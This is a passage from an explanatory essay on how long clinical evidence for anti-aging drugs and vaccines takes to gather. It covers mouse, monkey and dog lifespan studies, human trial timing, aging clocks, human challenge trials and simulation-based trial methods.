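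The programme's best-known result came in 2009 and owed something to an accident. The researchers had planned to give young mice rapamycin, a drug that suppresses the immune system in transplant patients, but it broke down in the food. By the time they had found a coating to protect it, the mice were 600 days old, roughly like people of 60. The drug still worked. The age by which 90% of the mice had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males. Later tests used higher doses and combinations, and these are the largest gains in median lifespan that Austad and colleagues list:

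| Treatment | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| Rapamycin with acarbose, a diabetes drug | 29% | 22% |
| Rapamycin | 23% | 26% |
| Acarbose | 22% | 5% |
| 17α-estradiol, a weak form of oestrogen | 19% | no gain |
| 16α-hydroxyestradiol, a related hormone | 15% | shorter lives |
| Canagliflozin, another diabetes drug | 14% | no gain |

Most compounds fail, although scientists proposed each one because earlier evidence looked good. Strong and colleagues count 14 successes among the first 60 agents and 3 among the next 6, so about three-quarters failed. Austad and colleagues give a success rate of only about 15%, because they count a drug as a success only if it worked at the first dose tested. According to Fight Aging!'s *The Interventions Testing Program Shows that Another Eleven Compounds Do Not Slow* (2026), the programme reported that year on eleven more treatments, none of which lengthened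 life. Three of these were drugs that had worked before, this time given at other doses or from a later age.

Drugs that help one sex can harm the other. In mice, 16α-hydroxyestradiol and canagliflozin started at 16 months of age each lengthened male lives by about 15%, but shortened female lives by 7% and 6% respectively, according to *End-of-life pathology in UM-HET3 mice treated with 16 α‑hydroxyestradiol or late‑start canagliflozin*. Canagliflozin reaches a blood concentration about three times as high in old females as in old males, which may explain why it harms females. A one-year study in young animals would probably have missed this harm.

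These drugs may only prevent cancer, which kills about 80% of these mice, rather than slow aging. There is some evidence that rapamycin does more than prevent cancer. In mice killed at 22 months, before most would have died, nine of ten kinds of age-related damage were less common in the treated group. The difference was statistically significant for five, including damage to the heart, liver and tendons.

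Candidate drugs are no longer scarce. The ITP now receives more than 28 proposals a year, up from about four, according to UT San Antonio's *First national review of anti-aging compounds*. AI could help choose better candidates, but testing is the slow part. Finding a drug, correcting its dose and then trying it in a combination takes three rounds of testing, or 9 to 12 years.

Researchers can screen treatments more quickly by testing them first in worms, which age about 50 times faster than mice. One project proposes to test a million treatments on worms within a few years for less than $5 million. But metformin, nicotinamide riboside and alpha-ketoglutarate all lengthened the lives of worms and then did not do so in mice in the ITP. Nobody has enough data to say how often a drug that works in worms will work in mice.

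### Monkeys

Two American teams have tested whether eating less slows aging in primates. Calorie restriction, usually a cut of about 30%, had reliably lengthened the lives of rats and mice in experiments since the 1930s. In 1987 the National Institute on Aging began a study of rhesus monkeys, which often live past 25 in captivity. The University of Wisconsin began another in 1989.

Twenty years later, the Wisconsin team reported that 13% of its restricted monkeys had died of age-related causes, compared with 37% of those on a normal diet. In 2012 the NIA team reported that its restricted monkeys had lived no longer than the others. In a joint analysis published in 2017, the two teams attributed much of the disagreement to the studies' designs. In Wisconsin the comparison monkeys ate as much as they wanted of a food that was more than a quarter sugar. The NIA's comparison monkeys ate measured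 portions of a healthier diet and weighed less. The Wisconsin result may therefore show mainly that overeating is harmful.

Austad and colleagues conclude that thirty years of work did not settle whether calorie restriction slows aging in primates. Better planning might have prevented some of the problems, and an AI system that could predict how the diet would affect the result would have been useful in 1987. By 2012, though, any correction would have meant starting again with young monkeys.

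### Dogs

Pet dogs are a useful compromise between mice and people because they age roughly seven times as fast as people, share their homes and suffer from many of the same diseases. In the Test of Rapamycin in Aging Dogs (TRIAD), researchers from the Dog Aging Project give rapamycin or a placebo once a week to healthy dogs that are at least seven years old and weigh at least 20 kg. Each dog takes part for three years and has a check-up every six months, according to Texas A&M's *Dog Aging Project Receives $7 Million NIH Grant To Expand Clinical Trial*. Three years for a dog of this age and size correspond to about twenty for a person.

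The main endpoint of the Test of Rapamycin in Aging Dogs (TRIAD) is lifespan, and the researchers also measure heart function, mobility and cognition. If the trial enrolls its target of 580 dogs, it should have an 80% chance of detecting a 9% change in lifespan. It had no results as of December 2025 (Coleman, 2025).

Recruitment is the main problem for the TRIAD trial, and is taking longer than the three years each dog spends in it. Urban Dog's *Dogs Wanted for The Dog Aging Project's TRIAD Program* reports that by early 2026, 235 dogs had enrolled and more than 42 of them had finished their three years. The organisers hoped to enrol the remaining 345 by the end of 2026 and finish the trial by 2029, but they had recruited only about 50 dogs a year since 2021. Unless the new clinics have raised that rate several times over, the result will probably come in the 2030s.

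The San Francisco company Loyal has recruited much faster. Its STAY trial tests LOY-002, a daily pill meant to correct metabolic changes in older dogs. Pet Insight's *Loyal Launches 1,000-Dog Clinical Trial Nationwide for Drug to Extend Healthy Lifespan* (2024) reported the first dose in February 2024, and by July 2025 the company had enrolled 1,300 dogs at 70 clinics. The trial will compare the treated and placebo groups on lifespan, frailty and quality of life.

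Loyal may be able to sell the pill before then. Under a form of conditional approval for animal drugs, the FDA requires full evidence on safety and manufacturing but only a "reasonable expectation of effectiveness". The agency accepted that the pill met this effectiveness standard in February 2025 and accepted the safety evidence in January 2026, Loyal (2026) announced. Only the manufacturing evidence still has to be accepted, according to dvm360 (2026). Loyal had hoped to start selling the pill in early 2025, but in January 2026 it expected to apply for conditional approval in 2027. The FDA had not approved the drug by late November 2026. If it does so in 2027, possibly before anyone knows whether the pill extends dogs' lives, LOY-002 will become the first drug approved for extending lifespan in any species.

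### How long a human trial would take

Among adults, the risk of dying in a given year doubles about every eight years of age. The British actuary Benjamin Gompertz described this pattern in 1825, and researchers can use it to calculate how quickly a trial could detect the effect of even a perfect drug.

Suppose the drug stops aging completely on the first day. The treated group's death rate then stays where it was, while the control group's rate keeps doubling every eight years. After t years the hazard ratio is

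HR(t) = 1 ÷ 2^(t/8) = 2^(−t/8).

The ratio of the treated group's death rate to the untreated group's is 1 on the first day, because stopping aging doesn't lower the risk of dying that a 70-year-old already has. The ratio falls to 0.92 after one year, 0.65 after five and 0.5 after eight. If the drug slows aging by 20% instead, the treated group's death rate doubles every ten years rather than every eight, and the ratio is 2^(t/10) ÷ 2^(t/8) = 2^(−t/40), where t is the number of years. This gives 0.92 after five years and 0.84 after ten.

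The table shows how long a trial of 70-year-olds would need to run to have a 90% chance of detecting each effect on deaths. It assumes that half the participants take the drug, that everyone joins on the same day, and that 2% of people die in the year after turning 70, which is close to the American figure. The calculation adds up the expected difference in deaths over time, allowing for the drug's growing effect, and applies the standard test for comparing survival.

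| Effect of the drug | 10,000 participants | 100,000 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Aging stops | 4.7 years | 2.2 years |
| Aging slows by half | 7.1 years | 3.4 years |
| Aging slows by 20% | 12 years | 6 years |

Enrolling ten times as many participants only cuts the wait by about half, because the benefit is so small at first. A statistical test that gave more weight to later deaths would shorten the wait by perhaps another tenth. But trial volunteers tend to be healthier than average. If their death rate were half as high, the shortest trial with 10,000 people would last almost six years instead of 4.7.

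These figures fit rapid forecasts better than one might expect. If AI produced a drug in 2028 that stopped aging, a trial starting in 2030 could show fewer deaths by about 2035, within Amodei's time frame. If the drug instead slowed aging by 20%, which would still be a major medical advance, the same trial would finish in 2042.

Even the faster result would not show whether the drug had stopped aging. In the trial where aging stops, the treated group would have about 19% fewer deaths overall by year 4.7, and a drug that cut everyone's risk by a constant 19% without affecting aging would give the same total. The researchers could look for a benefit that grows from year to year, but with about 1,000 deaths they would have slightly less than an even chance of confirming the growth. The distinction matters because, on these assumptions, a 70-year-old could expect to live another 16 years without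 a drug, 18 with the constant reduction, and 50 if aging never resumed.

A clear trend over five years also would not show what happens in year fifteen. The body might adapt to the drug, or damage that the drug does not prevent might begin to kill people at 85. The trial with 20% slowing has the same weakness, although its twelve years would provide more data. In this sense, Amodei's footnote is correct that people might double their lifespan and not yet know it.

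### The TAME trial

Researchers can get an answer sooner by counting diseases as well as deaths. Nir Barzilai, of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York, and his colleagues have proposed a trial called Targeting Aging with Metformin (TAME). They would give metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, or a placebo to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 without diabetes. The trial would run for about six years at 14 American centres. Its main endpoint is the time until a participant dies or develops one of several diseases of old age, such as heart disease, cancer or dementia.

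The designers chose this endpoint because a trial that counted only deaths would take longer. Under the event formula, detecting a 20% reduction with 90% power requires 844 events. Among 3,000 people aged about 70, that many deaths would take roughly eleven years. If 6% of the placebo group died or developed one of the diseases each year, the trial would reach 844 events in a little over six years.

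In 2015 Barzilai and others met the FDA, which does not recognise aging as a disease that a drug can treat. The agency was willing to accept the combined endpoint, which removed what many had considered the main legal obstacle. The trial has still not started because nobody has funded it. Austad and colleagues put the cost at about $50 million and say that appeals to the National Institutes of Health, foundations and private donors have all failed. Metformin is off patent, so no company would profit from a good result. The $50 million is less than 3% of what Isomorphic Labs raised in May 2026. If TAME had begun in 2016, it could have reported results in about 2022.

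Enthusiasm for metformin has since faded. In a 2014 study of British health records, diabetics taking metformin lived slightly longer than similar people without diabetes, but a 2022 Danish study did not find this. In the ITP, metformin alone did not significantly lengthen the lives of mice on the programme's standard statistical test. *The Gehan test identifies life-extending compounds overlooked by the log-rank test* (Jiang, Gelfond and colleagues, 2024) reported a benefit using a test that gives more weight to early deaths. This is weak support for a drug against aging, because changing the test after seeing the data makes false positives more likely.

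Austad's team writes that researchers choosing a drug today might prefer one like canagliflozin. Scientific opinion can change several times during one long trial, and because each trial costs $50 million, there will not be many. Austad's team calls the prospects for approving an anti-aging drug through traditional trials "quite discouraging".

### How biological-age clocks work

A biological-age clock could make these trials far shorter, if it measured aging correctly. Most clocks use DNA methylation, small chemical marks on DNA that help to control which genes are active. Researchers measure the marks at hundreds of thousands of sites in blood samples from many people. A program then selects the most informative sites and gives each a weight. In the simplest case the formula is

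predicted age = b₀ + b₁m₁ + b₂m₂ + … + bₙmₙ,

where each m is the share of DNA molecules that carry the mark at one site, and each b is a weight learned from the data. What the clock measures depends on what the program learned to predict.

- **Age in years.** Steve Horvath's clock of 2013 uses 353 sites and usually comes within about four years of a person's true age. Researchers treat the remaining difference as a sign of faster or slower aging. But a clock that predicted age perfectly would be useless for testing drugs, because no drug changes a person's date of birth.
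- **Risk of death.** PhenoAge (2018) and GrimAge (2019) learned to predict blood measurements, and in GrimAge's case also smoking history, that are associated with dying sooner. They predict death better than Horvath's clock does.
- **Speed of decline.** DunedinPACE (2022) comes from about 1,000 people born in the New Zealand city of Dunedin in 1972–73. Researchers tracked 19 measures of their health, including blood pressure, cholesterol, kidney function and gum disease, between the ages of 26 and 45. The clock estimates from one blood sample how fast a person is declining, with 1 as the normal rate.

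Austad and colleagues compare a measure of age to a car's odometer and a measure of the rate of aging to its speedometer. To find the rate of aging from a measure of age, a researcher has to take the measurement twice, with enough time in between for some aging to occur.

This comparison helps explain a puzzling result from CALERIE, a two-year trial in which 220 healthy American adults either ate normally or tried to cut their calories by 25%. Those trying to cut managed about 12% on average. In 2023 Reem Waziry, Daniel Belsky and colleagues reported that this group's pace of aging, as measured by DunedinPACE, had slowed by 2% to 3%, while their PhenoAge and GrimAge had not changed significantly.

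The clocks' results may be compatible. People who age 2.5% more slowly for two years end up about 18 days younger biologically than they would otherwise have been. PhenoAge and GrimAge can be wrong by several years, so they had little chance of detecting an effect this small, and their results are not evidence against it.

The DunedinPACE result may instead reflect weight loss, which is good for health but is not the same as slower aging. The 19 measures behind DunedinPACE include body mass, blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar, all of which improve when people lose weight, and the CALERIE participants lost a good deal. The participants were between 21 and 50 when they joined, so few of them will die soon, and researchers would have to follow them for decades to tell the two explanations apart.

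### Insilico's report on rentosertib

On 7 September 2026, Insilico announced that patients taking its lung drug rentosertib had become younger according to several aging clocks. Their predicted age fell by about three years on average, and by as much as six on one measure, Vincent (2026) reported for Fortune in *Insilico’s co-CEO hopes ‘we might have a chance to stop biological aging’*. The company's shares rose 11%. Feng Ren, its co-chief executive, spoke of a chance to stop biological aging.

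The size of the fall is a reason for doubt. Patients in rentosertib's completed lung trial took the drug for 12 weeks. If the blood samples come from that trial, stopping aging completely would have left the patients about three months younger than untreated patients by the end. A fall of three years would mean that the drug had reversed aging more than ten times as fast as people normally age. The clocks much more likely responded to something else.

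Illness may raise the age that a clock predicts. Scarring of the lungs, for example, changes many proteins in the blood, and those changes may lead a clock trained on healthy people to predict a higher age. A drug that calmed the disease would then lower the predicted age even if the rest of the body went on aging as before. There is good evidence that illness affects clocks in this way. In 2023 Jesse Poganik and colleagues found that patients' predicted age rose around emergency hip surgery and returned to its earlier level within about a week, which is too quick to reflect ordinary aging and its reversal.

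Chance may also have played a part. The lung trial was small, and the more clocks a company tries, the more impressive its best result will look. Vincent gives the falls for treated patients but no placebo figures, so some of the fall could come from patients who happened to have unusually high readings at the start. The larger and longer phase 3 trial will be a better test, but it will still show only what happens to clocks in people with a serious lung disease.

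### Clocks as a shortcut

Aging clocks could make trials shorter and smaller. CALERIE got a result on the DunedinPACE clock after one year with about 200 people, whereas a trial that measures deaths needs thousands of people for five years or more. With a reliable clock, researchers could run one-year trials of many drugs at once, keep the best, adjust the doses and repeat. Four or five such rounds would fit into Amodei's 5 to 10 years. Each trial would cost little enough that someone might sponsor tests of off-patent drugs like metformin.

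Work on mice offers some support for the hope that treatments for aging can be tested faster. Austad and colleagues describe 12 traits, such as changes in fat tissue and in certain brain proteins, that differ between normal mice and nearly all kinds of slow-aging mice. The differences are present at 12 months of age, after eight months of treatment, and researchers can measure them in 10 to 20 mice of each sex. If these traits prove reliable, a test would take about a quarter as long as a full lifespan study and cost a twentieth as much.

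Badenoch and colleagues used machine learning to analyze 1,051 small molecules in the blood of 12-month-old mice. They trained a model on data from untreated mice and mice given four treatments known to lengthen life, then tested it on mice given a fifth. They repeated this until each treatment had been left out once. For all five, the model correctly predicted longer lives in males. This is a much better test than most human clocks have had, because the predictions could be checked against real lifespans.

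The same model also predicted longer lives for females that had taken 17α-estradiol or canagliflozin, neither of which lengthens female lives. Austad's team takes this as a sign that some changes linked to slow aging occur in both sexes, but for anyone using the model to choose drugs, these predictions are false positives. The team has not yet shown that the model can reject drugs that fail in both sexes, as most candidates do.

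The evidence in people is thinner. Clocks predict who will die sooner across large groups, but so did HDL cholesterol and extra heartbeats, and raising HDL or suppressing the extra beats did not help patients. A clock also needs to be precise enough to follow one person through a trial. In 2022 Albert Higgins-Chen and colleagues tested the same blood samples twice with six well-known clocks and found differences of up to nine years between the two readings. They also found a way to remove most of this noise, so precision is probably the easiest of these problems to solve.

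The harder problem is still that no drug is known to slow human aging, so researchers have none to check a clock against. Austad and colleagues point out that this lack of examples also limits AI. A program can learn to tell dogs from cats by training on many pictures of both, but there are few examples of drugs that lengthen life, even in mice. A more powerful program trained on the same blood samples would still learn what accompanies old age, not what happens when a treatment slows aging.

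Large searches make this problem worse. An AI system that screens thousands of compounds for ones that lower an aging clock's reading will probably find some that directly change the methylation marks or blood proteins it measures without otherwise changing the body.

Completed trials could provide a partial check. In DO-HEALTH, a European trial of 2,157 people aged 70 and over, some participants took omega-3 fatty acids for three years. Heike Bischoff-Ferrari and colleagues reported in 2025 that omega-3 had slowed several clocks by about three to four months among 777 of the participants. Yet in the full trial, it had not significantly improved blood pressure, physical performance or memory, or reduced fractures. Both results can be right, because a trial of that size could not detect the benefit of being a few months younger.

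Better evidence would come from trials in which a drug clearly reduced deaths and the researchers kept blood samples. Trials of statins and blood-pressure drugs would qualify, though a clock that tracked those drugs' benefits might still fail for a drug that acts on aging itself. TAME's designers planned to collect blood to compare changes in the clocks with the diseases and deaths that followed.

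## Human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment, so they don't have to wait for participants to catch the infection by chance. Researchers who study aging have no equivalent shortcut.

### How researchers infect volunteers

The hardest choice is often the dose. If it is too small, few people in the comparison group fall ill and the trial cannot show whether the vaccine works, but too large a dose can overwhelm an effective vaccine. In typhoid studies some sixty years ago, doses of 1 million to 10 million bacteria overwhelmed vaccines known to be effective. *Efficacy and immunogenicity of a Vi-tetanus toxoid conjugate vaccine* (Jin, Gibani and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of two typhoid vaccines in Oxford that used only 10,000 to 50,000 bacteria. The strain came from a carrier in Baltimore, and earlier challenge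 studies had shown how it behaved in volunteers.

The Oxford team screened 207 people, using checks that included blood tests and gallbladder scans, and enrolled 112. About a month after vaccination, the volunteers drank a solution to neutralise their stomach acid, then drank the typhoid bacteria. They lived at home but came to the clinic every day for two weeks. The researchers counted someone as infected if the bacteria appeared in their blood or a fever of at least 38°C lasted 12 hours. Anyone who met either condition started antibiotics, and everyone else took them on day 14.

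Cholera challenge trials require a hospital ward. Chen, Cohen and colleagues (2016) describe one in *Single-dose Live Oral Cholera Vaccine CVD 103-HgR Protects Against Human Experimental Infection*. Staff weighed the volunteers' diarrhoea and gave them one and a half times as much fluid to drink. The endpoint was a loss of three litres, which could kill an untreated adult. Volunteers received antibiotics once they had lost five litres, or on day four at the latest.

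A vaccine's measured efficacy, the percentage by which it reduces cases, depends heavily on what counts as a case. In *An Intranasal Proteosome-Adjuvanted Trivalent Influenza Vaccine Is Safe, Immunogenic & Efficacious*, two doses of the flu vaccine had an efficacy of 44% to 66% against any flu symptoms, but 100% against confirmed infection with fever.

### Fewer people, but not always fewer months

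In a field trial, researchers vaccinate people where the disease is common and wait for natural infections. Patel, Liang and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Efficacy of typhoid conjugate vaccine* that they needed at least 30 cases to have 90% power if the vaccine prevented 75% of cases. With two equal groups, the average rate of illness across the trial is (1 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.625 times the unvaccinated rate. The number of participants needed for a one-year trial is therefore 30 ÷ (0.625 × the yearly rate among the unvaccinated).

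| Illness among the unvaccinated | Participants needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 a year | 4.8 million for a year |
| 183 in 100,000 a year (typhoid in the Malawi trial) | about 26,000 for a year |
| 342 in 100,000 a year (typhoid in the Nepal trial) | about 14,000 for a year |
| 5 in 100 a year | about 1,000 for a year |
| 77 in 100 within two weeks (the Oxford challenge) | about 60 for two weeks |

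At the lowest incidence, a field trial is not feasible, and a challenge trial may be the only way to measure efficacy. At higher incidences, a challenge trial still needs fewer participants than a field trial but is not always faster. The Oxford team took almost 15 months to enrol the 112 volunteers in its challenge trial, so the last volunteer finished about 16 months after the first joined. *Efficacy of typhoid conjugate vaccine in Nepal* (Shakya, Voysey and colleagues, 2021) describes a field trial that enrolled 20,019 children in under five months and had a year of results on all of them by month 17.

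The challenge trial still produced results first, because the team could start it two years before anyone had organised the field trial. *Controlled human infectious models, a path forward in uncovering immunological correlates* reports that the challenge trial's data helped persuade the World Health Organization's advisers to recommend the vaccine in October 2017. The Nepal team enrolled its first child the following month.

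Challenge trials could be very useful if AI produced many candidate vaccines, since each test needs few people. But at the Oxford team's pace, one unit could test little more than one vaccine a year. This limit is institutional rather than biological, and governments would have to pay for more units and staff to raise it.

### How well the results carry over

In the Oxford trial, 24 of 31 people in the control group developed typhoid, compared with 13 of 37 who had received the newer vaccine. The vaccine's efficacy was 55% (95% interval 27% to 72%). It was later 79% over two years in Nepal and 78% over a median of 4.3 years in Malawi, so the challenge trial underestimated it.

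Jin and colleagues had suspected this. Their dose was probably higher than most people normally encounter, and their daily blood tests caught mild infections that a field trial would miss. When they counted only people who had a fever followed by bacteria in the blood, efficacy rose to 87%. But they chose that definition after seeing the data, and the confidence interval was wide, from 47% to 97%.

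In a cholera challenge trial, 39 of 66 volunteers on placebo reached the endpoint of three litres of diarrhoea. Only 2 of 35 vaccinated volunteers did so when Chen's team infected them ten days after the dose, and 4 of 33 when it waited three months, giving efficacies of 90% and 80%. These results may have been too optimistic for the people who most need a vaccine. The FDA approved the vaccine, Vaxchora, for adult travellers in June 2016, its first approval based on a challenge trial, according to the University of Maryland School of Medicine's *FDA Approves Vaccine for Cholera Invented and Developed at University of Maryland*.

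All the challenge volunteers were American adults, few of whom would have been exposed to cholera before. *Safety and Utilization Review for the Pediatric Advisory Committee* (Ayyala and Alimchandani, 2025) notes that the vaccine's label still lists its effectiveness as not established in people who live in cholera-affected areas. An earlier version of the vaccine had an efficacy of only 14% in a large field trial in Jakarta, but seemed to prevent about 80% of cases during an outbreak in Micronesia. The review *Cholera* suggests that so many people in Jakarta received the vaccine that it also protected their unvaccinated neighbours, which would have made it look less effective than it was.

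Vaxchora also shows that a challenge trial may affect only a small part of a vaccine's history. Scientists developed the weakened strain in the 1980s, and a Swiss company sold it abroad until 2004. Production stopped after a takeover. Another company, PaxVax, acquired the rights in 2009 and needed seven more years to get American approval.

In malaria challenge trials, researchers let infected mosquitoes bite volunteers, then test the volunteers' blood and treat them once parasites appear. *Comparison of Clinical and Parasitological Data from Controlled Human Malaria Infection Trials* (Roestenberg, O'Hara and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 128 such infections at two European centres. The malaria vaccine RTS,S protected six of seven volunteers in a challenge study published in 1997. In the phase 3 trial in African children, efficacy was only about 30%, according to *Vaccine value profile for schistosomiasis*.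 The volunteers were exposed to one strain of the parasite soon after their last dose, whereas the children were exposed to many strains over several years, as the vaccine's protection faded. The World Health Organization recommended RTS,S for wide use in 2021, 24 years after the challenge result.

A challenge trial can overestimate or underestimate how many cases a vaccine will prevent, so it is better for choosing between candidates than for predicting that number.

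### Why challenge trials did not speed up the COVID-19 vaccines

*Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, March 2020) proposed replacing the usual phase 3 efficacy trials of COVID-19 vaccines with challenge trials in healthy people aged roughly 20 to 45. Christopher Chiu of Imperial College London recalls in *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies* that Britain's Vaccine Taskforce commissioned a group early that year to prepare for such studies. But the government didn't announce the main funding until October, and the first volunteers received the virus on 6 March 2021, three months after Britain began vaccinating people.

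A challenge virus has to meet the same manufacturing standards as a medicine. Technicians take it from a patient, grow it in a certified laboratory and check it for contaminants. In the UK's COVID-19 challenge trial, this work, ethical approval and preparing the quarantine unit took most of the four and a half months between the funding announcement and the first infection.

Researchers then had to find a dose. Ben Killingley and colleagues gave 36 volunteers aged 18 to 30 the smallest dose that a laboratory could measure. The study did not test a vaccine. Volunteers spent at least 14 days in quarantine. Of the 34 people in the main analysis, 18 developed a sustained infection, and *Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection* reports that none became seriously unwell. The team infected the last of the volunteers in July 2021 and published the results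 in 2022.

If Britain had started on 11 January 2020, the day the genetic sequence came out, and each step had taken as long as it actually did, the virus would have been ready in late May and the dose-finding complete in late September. If the team had vaccinated people in the meantime, it might have had an efficacy result in October, only a few weeks before Pfizer's. With both steps done in half the time, the method would have been ready in May and could have given a result during the summer. Regulators would still have needed safety data from thousands of people.

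Supporters of challenge trials argue that governments could do much of the preparation before the next pandemic by maintaining quarantine units and virus-production laboratories, agreeing protocols with regulators and keeping lists of screened volunteers. Some of this work has begun. In September 2026, *A Canadian first* (Chin, 2026) reported that researchers in Montreal and Halifax had started to infect volunteers with flu, partly to build expertise for future pandemics. Laboratories cannot produce a new virus before it appears, but practice with related viruses should make the first dose-finding study quicker.

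Challenge trials can also stop working as people become immune. In *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection* (2024), Jackson, Marshall and colleagues gave the original virus to people who already had antibodies, and struggled to produce lasting infections even after raising the dose 10,000-fold. Chiu's group and its partners now want to test vaccines that block transmission. Their consortium, MUSICC, was recruiting for its second study in August 2026.

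### The ethical dispute

Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith argued that the extra risk to volunteers could be small. Young, healthy people rarely died of COVID-19, and the proposal favoured recruiting people who lived where the virus was spreading, many of whom would have caught it anyway. In the trial they would have immediate medical care. Other supporters pointed out that surgeons let healthy people donate a kidney, an operation that kills about 3 donors in 10,000, to help one patient, while a faster vaccine could save many thousands.

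In late 2020 the bioethicist Jeffrey Kahn and colleagues replied that such trials were unethical for the time being, because doctors had no reliable cure for COVID-19 and knew little about its long-term effects, and the trials might not produce a vaccine any sooner. A volunteer's death could also damage public trust in vaccines. The group did not object to challenge trials in general, since one of its members, Wilbur Chen, had led the Vaxchora trial.

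Later events gave each side some support. No volunteer became seriously ill, but 36 people are far too few to rule out a risk of one in a thousand. *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* reports that infected volunteers scored slightly lower on cognitive tests than uninfected ones for up to a year, although none of them noticed a problem. The groups were small and not randomly assigned, so the infection may not be the cause. Still, nobody could have described this kind of effect on a consent form in 2020. The critics were also right about speed, though supporters can fairly answer that the late start was a choice.

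Field trials also depend on people falling ill. The control group in the Nepal trial had 62 cases of typhoid, all in children whose parents had consented for them. In Oxford's control group, 24 people fell ill, all of them adults who had chosen the risk and whom doctors were monitoring for the first symptoms. A challenge trial may therefore cause less illness overall if it can replace a field trial. This argument is weaker when researchers still need a field trial afterwards.

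Payment and compensation also matter, especially in poorer countries. Kestelyn's *Balancing altruism, risk and ethics* describes a survey of 242 health students in Vietnam, who supported challenge studies cautiously and preferred ordinary trials. They were more willing to take part if they were assured of rescue treatment and long-term compensation for harm.

### Hepatitis C and other new models

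Preparing a challenge trial takes a long time even without an emergency, as hepatitis C shows. A hepatitis C vaccine is hard to test any other way because the virus is difficult to grow in a laboratory and has no suitable animal model. The only large field trial, in people who inject drugs, took years, and the vaccine did not prevent chronic infection.

Modern drugs make it conceivable to infect volunteers with hepatitis C deliberately. The *Joint Statement on Hepatitis C Human Challenge Studies* (2023) reports that these drugs cure over 98% of people without advanced liver scarring, and proposes leaving volunteers infected for at most six months. Part of that wait is biological, because about a quarter of people clear the virus unaided within six months, and researchers have to give the immune system time before they can tell whether a vaccine helped.

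The Oxford-led project won about £1.1 million in May 2024, as Oxford BRC's *Funding announced for hepatitis C controlled human infection model trial* (2024) reports. Its first stage only collects infected blood from up to ten patients. ISRCTN's *Hepatitis C Inoculum Trial (HIT)* (2026) records ethical approval in January 2026, a planned start that slipped from March to June, and planned completion in December 2027. The team then plans to infect and cure about 20 volunteers to show that the method is safe. On that schedule, the first vaccine test would probably not begin before 2029.

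Other groups are extending the method to infections that once seemed too risky. In schistosomiasis, the eggs of parasitic worms cause most of the harm, so researchers infect volunteers with worms of only one sex, which cannot produce eggs. Dengue is difficult because a second infection can be worse than the first. *Dengue virus controlled human challenge reveals that preexisting immunity shapes viral replication* (Odio, Aogo and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this problem in 45 healthy adults. CNA (2026) reported in June that doctors in Singapore had given five people a weakened dengue virus and would check on them for three years.

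### What researchers cannot test this way

A challenge trial requires a disease that doctors can cure or that passes by itself without lasting harm. This excludes dangerous, untreatable infections, for which a vaccine may matter most. Challenge trials also largely exclude infants, old people and the chronically ill, who often respond differently to vaccines.

Small trials also provide little evidence about safety. Chen's team gave Vaxchora to 95 people, and a group of that size has a 38% chance of missing a harm that affects 1% of recipients. PaxVax needed another trial with about 3,000 people. Researchers can't speed up the loss of immunity either, so they still have to wait years to test whether protection lasts.

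Challenge trials therefore help most with Amodei's forecast for infectious disease. They remove the wait for exposure, but not the time a disease takes to develop after it. In the Oxford trial, typhoid appeared about six days after infection. Cancer and dementia usually develop over many years, and no doctor could start either in a healthy volunteer and promise to reverse it. Aging has no exposure to bring forward, because it has already begun in every participant. Even for hepatitis C, a challenge trial could show within months that a vaccine prevents chronic infection, but the resulting fall in liver cancer would take decades to appear.

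## Computer simulation, digital twins and external control arms

Researchers can't give a volunteer cancer or dementia, but they can try to calculate how a patient would fare. People use the word "simulation" for at least four methods, which save different amounts of time:

- A program calculates what happens inside a virtual body or a virtual medical device.
- A program predicts how each patient in a trial would fare without the treatment. This prediction is often called a digital twin.
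- Researchers replace the trial's control group with an external control arm, a comparison group built from past trials or health records.
- A program forecasts whether a trial will succeed, and a company uses the forecast to decide whether to run it.

### Virtual diabetics and virtual breasts

Simulated bodies have had their clearest success in type 1 diabetes, in which people make almost no insulin. An "artificial pancreas" reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and tells a pump how much insulin to deliver. In January 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua as a substitute for animal tests of the programs that control these pumps. Boris Kovatchev and colleagues described it in 2009. It contains 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) and also imitates the errors of real sensors and pumps. In outline, it calculates

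change in blood glucose = glucose from food + glucose from the liver − glucose used by tissues − glucose lost in urine.

Further equations describe how insulin changes each term. The Padua group developed the underlying model using data from 204 healthy people who ate a meal containing traceable glucose, then adapted it to diabetes.

The simulator worked because physiologists already understood this system well. A few quantities account for most of its behaviour, a sensor measures the most important one directly, and the effects of a meal or a dose of insulin appear within hours, so researchers could check a prediction the same day. Even so, the first version handled low blood sugar poorly, and the team later added glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar.

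The FDA still required trials in people. One Virginia program reached the market as Control-IQ in December 2019, almost twelve years after the FDA accepted the simulator. In its main trial, which followed 168 people for six months, glucose stayed in the target range for 11 percentage points more of the day with the system than with the comparison treatment.

In another project, VICTRE, FDA scientists simulated a whole imaging trial to test whether tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast, finds more tumours than an ordinary mammogram. Aldo Badano and colleagues (2018) generated 2,986 virtual breasts, inserted artificial tumours into some, calculated the path of the X-rays and had a program read the images. They scored each method by the chance that the program would rate an image with a tumour as more suspicious than one without. Tomosynthesis scored 0.059 higher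 overall.

Badano's team called the result consistent with an earlier trial that used real women and radiologists. The two agreed for solid masses, with a gain of 0.090 in the simulation and 0.065 in the human trial. For calcifications, tiny mineral specks that can be a sign of cancer, the simulation showed a gain of 0.027 and the human trial a loss of 0.047. These differ by about 2.3 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Physicists know very precisely how X-rays pass through tissue, but the program that read the images imitated a radiologist less accurately. The simulation also covered only detection, so it could not show whether finding more tumours prevents deaths, which depends on how the tumours would have grown.

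### Predicting each patient's untreated course

Digital twins leave the randomised trial in place and make its result more precise. In prognostic covariate adjustment (PROCOVA), a method from the company Unlearn.AI, researchers first train a model on the control groups of past trials. They give it each new participant's details from before treatment, and it predicts that person's outcome on a placebo. The final analysis then fits the equation

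outcome = a + b × treatment + c × predicted outcome + error,

where treatment is 1 for the drug and 0 for the placebo, and b is the estimated benefit. The prediction explains some of the differences between patients, which leaves less noise around b.

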